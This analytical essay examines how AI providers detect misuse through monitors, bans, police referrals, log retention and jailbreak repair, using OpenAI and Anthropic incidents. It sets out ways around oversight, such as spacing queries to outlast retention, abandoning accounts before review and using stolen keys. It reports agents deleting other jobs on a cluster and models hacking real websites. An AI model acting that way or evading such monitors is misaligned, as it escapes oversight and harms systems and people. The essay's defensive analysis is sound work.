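Police referrals over violence are rare by comparison. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post of October 30 doesn't break the referrals down by place or outcome, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many referrals prevented violence or how many sent the police to someone harmless. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027.

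Reports of child sexual abuse are much more frequent. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for them, in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material when they learn of it, whereas a referral over violence usually depends on the company's own judgement. The evidence is also clearer, because software can identify known abuse images by comparing files' digital fingerprints, but no such comparison can show whether someone who writes about shooting people intends to do it. This technique, called hash matching, produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the center in the same six months.

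### How many harmful answers come before a ban

A ban can be slow to take effect. Suppose a user sends ten harmful queries a day, the model answers all of them, and the provider's monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each one. On average, the first flag comes at the 20th query (1/0.05), at the end of the second day. There is a 36% chance that the monitor flags none of the first 20.

A reviewer then takes two days to reach the case, during which the user sends 20 more queries. By the time of the ban, the user has 40 harmful answers, half of which came after the provider had its evidence.

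| Change to the example | Answers up to the deciding flag | Answers during review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Monitor flags 10% of harmful queries | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Review takes one day | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Provider pauses the account at the first flag | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review starts only after three flags | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Halving the review time helps as much as doubling the detection rate. It may also be easier, because the provider controls its own review queue but not how well an attacker disguises a request.

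If the banned user opens a new account and the provider doesn't recognise them, they get another 40 answers on average, which adds up to 200 over five accounts. A more careful user could abandon each account after one day. The monitor would flag about 40% of those accounts, but the bans would come two days later, after the user had left, so they wouldn't prevent any harmful answers.

Stopping a determined user therefore depends on recognising them when they return with a new account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, says the company may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts, and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Around November 2, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts can share one device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese press report on a wave of bans. If the provider in the example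 recognised and closed each new account within a day, the user would get ten more answers from it instead of 40.

The user could also move to another company. For child exploitation, OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange warning signs. Sharing this information makes bans more effective, but one company's mistake could also lead others to act against an innocent person.

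### Why one flag is seldom enough

Pausing the account at the first flag does best in the table, but harmless users get flagged too. Suppose an ordinary user also sends ten queries a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Over a year, the chance of at least one false flag is about 97%, so a provider that paused accounts at the first flag would eventually pause nearly all of its regular users.

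The provider could instead act only when a user gets three flags within one week. Under the same assumptions, the harmless user has roughly a 0.3% chance of reaching three flags in at least one week of the year, while the attacker has a 69% chance of reaching three in a given week. Counting flags over a short period therefore separates the two users very well, but the attacker gets more harmful answers before the provider acts.

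Counting flags to identify attackers works only if false alarms fall on users at random, and they don't. A monitor that mistakes one question about malware for an attack will probably make the same mistake about the next. A malware analyst could have 5% of their queries flagged, the same as an attacker, and a rule that only counts flags couldn't tell them apart. To do that, somebody has to read the conversations or find out who the user is.

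### Two operations that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of them show the uses and limits of account bans against professionals.

The first group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went unrecognised. Anthropic's account gives no date for the first misuse, but the operation lasted at least the several days the group spent taking apart a stolen vision system for drones.

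Losing access to Claude would slow this group down, since its method depended on constantly rebuilding its tools. But the group keeps the malware it has built and the hundreds of gigabytes of data it has stolen. Anthropic also shares what it learns with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. This information can still help after the ban, because a ministry that knows what to look for can search its own computers.

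The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private. The attackers stole keys to a victim's paid AI services and used one of them for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing another company's systems.

Three weeks is a long time at the speed these attackers worked. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even the two-day review in the earlier example would have left time for about 16 such break-ins, one after another.

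A stolen key also makes it less clear whom to act against. The account belonged to the organisation whose key was stolen, and closing it would have interrupted that organisation's legitimate work. Cancelling the key and telling the owner would stop the thief with less disruption, but the provider first has to notice that the account is being used differently.

### A ban eight months before a shooting

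In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a teenager in British Columbia. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, writes that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company also considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral.

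On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. She had opened a second ChatGPT account despite the company's systems for keeping banned users out. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this account only after the police had announced her name. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to DW.

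The monitor in this case flagged the user eight months before the attack, but the response failed. The ban closed one account without keeping her off the service, and the people who might have intervened in person did not know about her. Nobody knows whether a referral to the police would have prevented the attack, since they might have found no grounds to act.

A lower threshold would bring in more cases like this one, along with many more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 users banned for violent conversations would go on to attack someone. Referring all 10,000 would send the police to 9,999 people who would not. Some of those visits would be frightening, and a visit to someone in a mental health crisis could go wrong. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter may mean that it has lowered its threshold since the shooting, but there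 is no earlier figure to compare them with.

### Banning the wrong people

Providers can easily ban security researchers by mistake. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned one for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering (taking software apart to find out how it works). OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologized, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

According to the same report, many people complained on social media on November 8, 2026 that their ChatGPT accounts had vanished. Most of the complaints came from groups that may well have broken the rules, such as people who resold free credits or shared an account. Others said they had only used the service themselves, in one case to read research papers. These complaints are weak evidence of wrongful bans, because a reseller also has reason to claim innocence and OpenAI had made no statement at the time.

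Users appeal a ban through a link in the email that tells them about it, but some said they had received no email. Even if most of the bans were justified, users who don't know how to appeal can't get a mistaken one corrected.

A wrongly banned user loses more than a subscription. 机器之心 mentions saved prompts, half-finished projects and work due to clients. A freelancer who gets an account back after 11 days may already have missed a deadline. A provider could reduce this harm by letting suspended users download their old conversations, except those that are illegal or dangerous.

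Even a low error rate affects many people at this scale. If, hypothetically, 1% of Anthropic's 1.45 million bans over six months were mistaken, 14,500 users would have wrongly lost their accounts. The share of flags that justify a ban also varies. When the video company invideo AI tried OpenAI's new image classifier, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, so banning users on the flag alone would have meant four times as many bans.

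Vetting users in advance can prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic (2026) runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to do work that the company's safeguards would otherwise restrict. It is less useful to students and hobbyists who have no employer to vouch for them.

### What the provider has to keep

All of these responses depend on records, and different records serve different purposes:

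| Record | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | Check a flag, decide an appeal, search again with a better detector |
| Flags and scores | Count repeated violations |
| Payment, device and network details | Recognise a banned user's next account |
| Earlier warnings and bans | Decide how severe the next step should be |
| Identity and contact details | Alert a parent or refer a case to the police |

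The text is the most intrusive of these records and the hardest to replace. A provider that lost its flags could get them back by running its detector on the text again. Without the text, it could still count violations from the flags, but it could not check whether the flags were right. The researcher in the reverse engineering case would then have had to dispute a number without the text behind it.

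The provider deletes the text after a retention period, which limits what monitoring can find. If the period is 30 days, the competitor who wants the bakery's cake recipe can keep the log from ever containing two of their questions by asking one every five weeks. The provider could keep short summaries for longer, such as the marks in Magnet's checklist, which reveal much less than the conversations. But once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether a model's marks were correct.

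Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store what a customer sends or receives. Businesses that handle medical records or legal files have good reason to want these terms. Anthropic uses zero-retention settings, where eligible, when outside organisations test its models. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens but can't review it later.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says Anthropic wants to move towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. This would apply even to customers who had chosen zero retention. The main argument for the change concerns campaigns, such as cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, in which no single request looks harmful.

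A second argument is that records also protect the customer. Someone who steals a company's key may use it against that company's own systems, employees or customers. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. The blogger finds this argument better grounded, because any security team keeps logs for the same reason, but still expects some highly regulated customers to leave.

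Storing text also creates risks, because thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it and governments can demand it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 in emergencies. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a provider cannot hand over a conversation it has deleted.

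A provider that kept only flagged conversations would store almost nothing from ordinary users, and reviewers could still examine the flagged cases. But it would lose everything its monitor had missed, including whatever passed through while the monitor was switched off.

### Eleven months without filters or flags

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

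The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking as well as the logging of flags, so a dangerous request would have gone through without leaving any sign for a reviewer to notice. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers. It thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

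Anthropic had not kept the flags, but it still had the transcripts. They were probably worth keeping for another reason, since companies collect such conversations to train their models. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and mark harmful biological content. The search narrowed the material in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Exchanges in the affected period | About 133 million |
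| Transcripts flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Flagged transcripts from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Flagged transcripts from deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Flagged transcripts left over | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Because the text had been stored and a capable model had screened it, people had to read only 92 transcripts.

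The stored text also let Anthropic use a better detector, Sonnet 5, which did not exist when the gap opened in May 2025. Having the text gave the company grounds to conclude that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk. If Anthropic had kept exchanges for only 30 days, and traffic had been steady, more than 90% of them would have been gone by the time it noticed the gap.

In the review, Sonnet 5 read the contractors' messages but not Claude's answers, so a well-disguised request could have passed as harmless even if the answer revealed its purpose. Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that most of the conversations were short, but a decomposition attack also consists of short conversations, and a search that judged each transcript separately would probably miss it.

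The sampling of red-teaming transcripts is a bigger concern. Red-teamers are employed to ask for dangerous things, so the job is the best cover for someone who wants the answers, and Anthropic named it as a way in. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, staff read about 8% of the flagged transcripts. If ten of the 378 had come from a malicious contractor, the chance of staff reading none of those ten would have been about 43%. One person could have read the other 348 in a few days, though they might still have struggled to tell a genuine red-teamer from a false one.

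Anthropic now considers it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. Its first such report, from February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractors' platforms, and the company now rates the risk for that period as low. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects less to the mistake than to how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. He adds that when someone reports getting past the classifiers, there is a good chance that they went around them without finding a jailbreak. In that case, retraining the classifier on the conversation would not close the gap.

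Another incident in the same report shows how missing records limit an investigation. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did.

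## When late detection limits harm and when it does not

Retraining a classifier or closing an account can prevent only future harm. Stopping a fraudster who has sent a tenth of his planned messages prevents most of the harm. But if someone has already copied a dangerous recipe, changing the provider's system won't remove their copy. So the third premise of the case for late detection, that what a provider learns later can prevent enough further harm, holds for some kinds of misuse but not others.

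Peng and colleagues give three conditions for rapid response to limit real misuse. First, the provider has to find a new jailbreak before malicious users can exploit it, which is easier if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use techniques similar to those of malicious users. Second, the provider has to fix the weakness quickly, which requires procedures for building, testing and releasing updates. Third, each failure has to do little damage, so that little harm builds up before the fix.

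What people try first also matters. Users may test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Suppose the exposure window lasts eight days and the first dangerous use comes on the sixth. Dangerous users then have three days instead of eight. But the provider benefits from this delay only if its monitors notice the trivial uses. Anthropic points out that its weapons classifiers cover few subjects, so few people have a reason to break them. That should make jailbreaks rarer, but it also means fewer harmless users will give early warning of one.

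### A simple model of the harm

Let *n* be the number of successful uses of a jailbreak per day, *h* the average harm per use, and *W* the length of the exposure window in days. The harm from one jailbreak is

*nhW* + *U*

where *U* is the harm from uses that the provider never detects.

Suppose fraudsters use a jailbreak to write 100 scam emails a day, and each email costs its victims $20 on average. The emails do $16,000 of harm if the provider takes eight days to fix the jailbreak, but $4,000 if it takes two. A live check that blocked three quarters of the emails would also cut the harm to $4,000, even if the fix still took eight days.

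Neither figure includes *U*. If a monitor misses a well-disguised answer, the provider doesn't know there is anything to repair, so faster repairs don't help. Reducing *U* takes a better detector or another source of information, such as a bounty report.

After each repair, some time passes before someone finds the next jailbreak. If this gap lasts *G* days and the system is then exposed for *W* days until the next repair, it is exposed for *W*/(*G* + *W*) of the time.

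| Exposure window | Next jailbreak after 8 days | After 18 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 8 days | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 21 days | 72% | 54% | 26% |

The exposed share stays at 10% only if the gap is nine times as long as the window. If a provider takes eight days to notice and repair a jailbreak, attackers would have to take another 72 days to find the next one. The formula also assumes that attackers have only one working jailbreak at a time. If they find a second before the provider has repaired the first, the windows overlap, and the system may never be free of working jailbreaks.

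### Why sustained access matters

In May 2025, Anthropic based its case for its weapons safeguards on the expectation that people without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A jailbreak that worked for two days would not last long enough for such a project. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise connects universal jailbreaks with harmful processes that require many exchanges with a model.

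Suppose a project needs 40 answers, and the attacker has to spend three days trying out each answer before knowing what to ask next. With steady access, this takes 120 days. If jailbreaks work for only two days in every ten, access has always ended by the time the attacker is ready to ask the next question. The attacker then gets one answer every ten days and needs about 400 days. If jailbreaks work for only two days in every 20, the project takes about 800 days. The attacker also has to obtain a new jailbreak about 40 times, and the provider has another chance to notice each time the attacker returns.

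Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (ones anyone could find with a simple internet search) would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is up to 36 to 73 days a year, equivalent to one two-day window every 10 to 20 days. Anthropic gave no calculation for the forecast, but it did give reasons. Testers had found few such jailbreaks, and the company expected to learn of new ones through bounties and threat intelligence and to fix most of them quickly.

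### How the forecast turned out

By February 2026, the forecast looked too pessimistic. In that month's risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for these classifiers since May 2025, so the exposed share was zero as far as the company knew.

However, Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers had found privately, and it was still working on the most recent one when it published the report. In the formula, exposure stayed low because *G* was long, even though *W* was longer than planned. The result is therefore good evidence that the live classifiers were hard to break, but poor evidence that late detection and repair would have contained a public jailbreak.

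Anthropic also had limited means of finding jailbreaks that people kept secret. The February report says the company had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority. Its contractors found no universal jailbreaks in private forums or markets, but Anthropic concedes that they may not have gained access to the places where people share jailbreaks. *U* therefore remains unknown even when the count of public jailbreaks is zero.

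The August 2026 risk report disclosed a different kind of exposure, in which the weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. In 2025, Anthropic had written that it would treat a failure of its output classifiers as similar to, but worse than, a period with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such failures to be rare. By that standard, the roughly 50,000 contractors had the equivalent of a universal jailbreak for about 11 of the 14 months the forecast had covered by mid-July 2026.

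This shows that a long exposure window can open without a jailbreak, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which concerned jailbreaks that anyone could look up. In February 2026, when the contractor gap had been open for nine months, Anthropic described regular tests that sent identical prompts to its main platforms to check that they all blocked the same content.

thezvi draws another lesson from the August report, that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. If so, the bounty programme shows what its participants can find, and a well-funded attacker might find more.

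The forecast also covers only one company's defences against one group of harms. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, one of its authors combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Testers have also found a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. If attackers can choose from tens or hundreds of jailbreaks, fixing one hardly changes the exposed share.

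### Collecting everything in one window

Late detection can limit harm by cutting off an attacker who needs sustained access, but this fails if the attacker can collect all the answers in one short window and carry out the plan months later. Two days is enough time to ask hundreds of questions, including ones about what is likely to go wrong. The attacker can save the answers and take any later problems to a weaker model that has no safeguards.

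The share of time during which jailbreaks work hardly matters to such an attacker. If they work for two days in every 20, anyone willing to wait three weeks will have a chance to use one. The attacker still has the plan even if the provider discovers the conversation the next morning, closes the account and retrains the classifier by the end of the week.

Some attackers might need even less help. thezvi argues that a group may be missing only one or a few things, so a single exchange could remove what was holding it back. Anthropic's analysis concentrates on people with a basic scientific education, who would probably get stuck in many places, but a group with training and equipment might get stuck in only one.

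An experiment by Anthropic gives this objection some support. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Participants who could use the internet but not Claude scored 25% on average, while those with access to Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%.

All the participants still made critical mistakes. An attacker who discovered such a mistake in the laboratory would need help again, perhaps after losing access, which fits Anthropic's view that sustained access matters most. But the trial used Opus 4, which dates from May 2025, and Anthropic did not repeat it with the more capable Opus 4.6, so the results don't show how many critical mistakes people would make with a newer model.

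In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" of how likely this threat is. It provisionally excluded threats that don't require weeks of interaction from its main analysis, and it repeated its doubts in February 2026.

It replies that someone with months to spend on a project would benefit far more from repeated advice than from a single session. That is probably true, but a single session could still be enough for some attackers. It also replies that the live classifiers are meant to block short requests too, and that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, often much worse.

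In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons questions, the answers that passed contained, on average, about 69% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards. The true loss of detail may be smaller, because participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

The jailbreaks were also slow to use. Participants who had already answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. At three hours each, 40 answers would take 120 hours, and a two-day window has only 48. The participants also had an automated grader that scored each answer. A real attacker has no such grader and might not recognise a wrong answer until an experiment failed.

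These are good reasons to think that one short window would often not be enough. They are weaker if several people divide up the questions, or if the attacker has software that adapts the jailbreak automatically. The protection here comes from the live classifiers, which make jailbreaks hard to find and tedious to use. If an attacker needs only one window, the provider has to rely on blocking, because the repair protects only against later attackers.

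### Four kinds of misuse

Late detection is useful if much of the harm is still to come when the provider notices. The table compares four cases in which the provider recognises the harm a day after the first answer or action.

| Misuse | What it takes to do harm | When the harm happens | What the provider can still prevent a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated spam or fraud | Many messages | Over days or weeks | Most of it |
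| A single dangerous recipe | One answer | Possibly months later | Copies to other users |
| Bad advice to a person in crisis | One answer, or a long series of conversations | Possibly within minutes | Further bad advice |
| An agent attacking a live system | A few commands | Within minutes | Later stages of the attack |

Late detection works best for spam and fraud. Each message adds a little harm, so the formula applies almost unchanged. If jailbreaks work 20% of the time and the fraudster has no other tool, repairs prevent about 80% of the harm. A cheap live filter is still worthwhile, but it doesn't need to block every scam, so the provider can let some through to avoid refusing honest businesses that want help with a payment reminder. However, these messages are low-stakes only on average. A single email can cost a pensioner her savings, and she won't get them back when the provider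 closes the sender's account.

A dangerous recipe needs to be blocked before it reaches even one user, because that person can post it online, and closing the jailbreak afterward protects almost nobody. Stopping the answer midway is enough only if the crucial detail hasn't appeared yet, so the provider should hold back the whole answer when the subject is dangerous enough. After late detection, the provider can still tell the police what it found, which might prevent an attack if the recipe takes months to use.

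The chance of stopping an attack later also depends on the weapon. Anthropic thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably take many attacks, giving the authorities opportunities to notice before the harm reached that scale. It sees less chance of early warning with a biological weapon that could start a pandemic. Blocking harmful outputs therefore matters even more for biology, because there may be no later chance to stop the attack.

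For a person in crisis, harm can follow within minutes. If someone writes at night that they cannot go on and the model's answer encourages them to give up, a review the next morning is too late, so a check has to run before the answer appears. The service then has to replace the bad answer with a supportive one and a way to reach a human being, because a blank screen or an error message could make the person feel more alone.

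Blocking harmful answers should be easier when the user is in crisis than when the user is developing a weapon. Most people in crisis are not trying to fool the classifier, so it should perform closer to how it does in ordinary tests. A false alarm also does less damage if the replacement answer is kind and the conversation can continue. Late detection can help when the danger builds over weeks, for instance if a model gradually reinforces someone's belief that their family is against them. Each answer might not be bad enough to block on its own, but a monitor that compares conversations could detect the change in time for someone to help.

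An agent that acts on a live system leaves the least time to prevent harm. If it runs a command every ten seconds, a monitor that reacts after 20 seconds lets only two through, but one of them could delete a database. The provider can check the commands that are hard to reverse before they run, and review the others afterwards. If 2% of the 360 commands in an hour are hard to reverse and each check takes two seconds, the checks add about 14 seconds.

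When one of OpenAI's monitors pauses an agent in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This protects an honest user from a misbehaving agent, but a malicious user would approve the action. Against malicious users, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's refusals, live classifiers and restricted access, and uses offline detection as a further layer. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still planned to offer the model's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

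Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5. It expected to block penetration testing and other high-risk security work until it had better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate. Blocking this work denies honest professionals useful help, but banning a user after a break-in would not undo the break-in.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded test runs of its agents and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites, according to thezvi. The review came only after similar events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others. The review gave Anthropic a chance to correct its tests, but the three websites had already been hacked.

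### Holding back new models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Eadicicco reported in CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep pace with development.

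Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the announcement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues there that the size of the risks depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they use, how they test them and whether they are willing to hold a model back.

Anthropic decided to wait to release its next model rather than rely on late detection to deal with misuse. It already had bounties, procedures for retraining classifiers and a team that closes accounts, so the decision implies that it did not consider these sufficient for a more capable model without better filters.

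In the harm model, a more capable AI can increase *h*, the harm per successful use, while the time needed for a repair stays the same. If each use becomes ten times as harmful, the provider would have to shorten a two-day window to less than five hours to keep the total harm from one jailbreak constant. But putting a retrained classifier into production can take days, and somebody has to discover the jailbreak first. If the provider can't shorten the window that much, it has to reduce the number of successful uses, either by blocking more attempts with better filters or by pausing to keep the model away from the public.

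However, the decision is limited evidence against relying on late detection. The pause applies to new models, and Anthropic still offers its existing ones with both live blocking and later review. Better systems for flagging misuse could include offline monitors as well as live filters. Amodei also had a political aim. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants laws to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Pausing its own releases lets Anthropic show that such a rule is workable.

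Waiting also weakens rapid response, which relies on examples of attacks on a model in use. A model that the public can't reach attracts few attacks. Bounty hunters and automated red-teaming can supply some examples before release. A limited release to vetted customers would add ordinary traffic, which helps to measure false alarms, but it would reveal less about real attackers because vetting is meant to keep them out.
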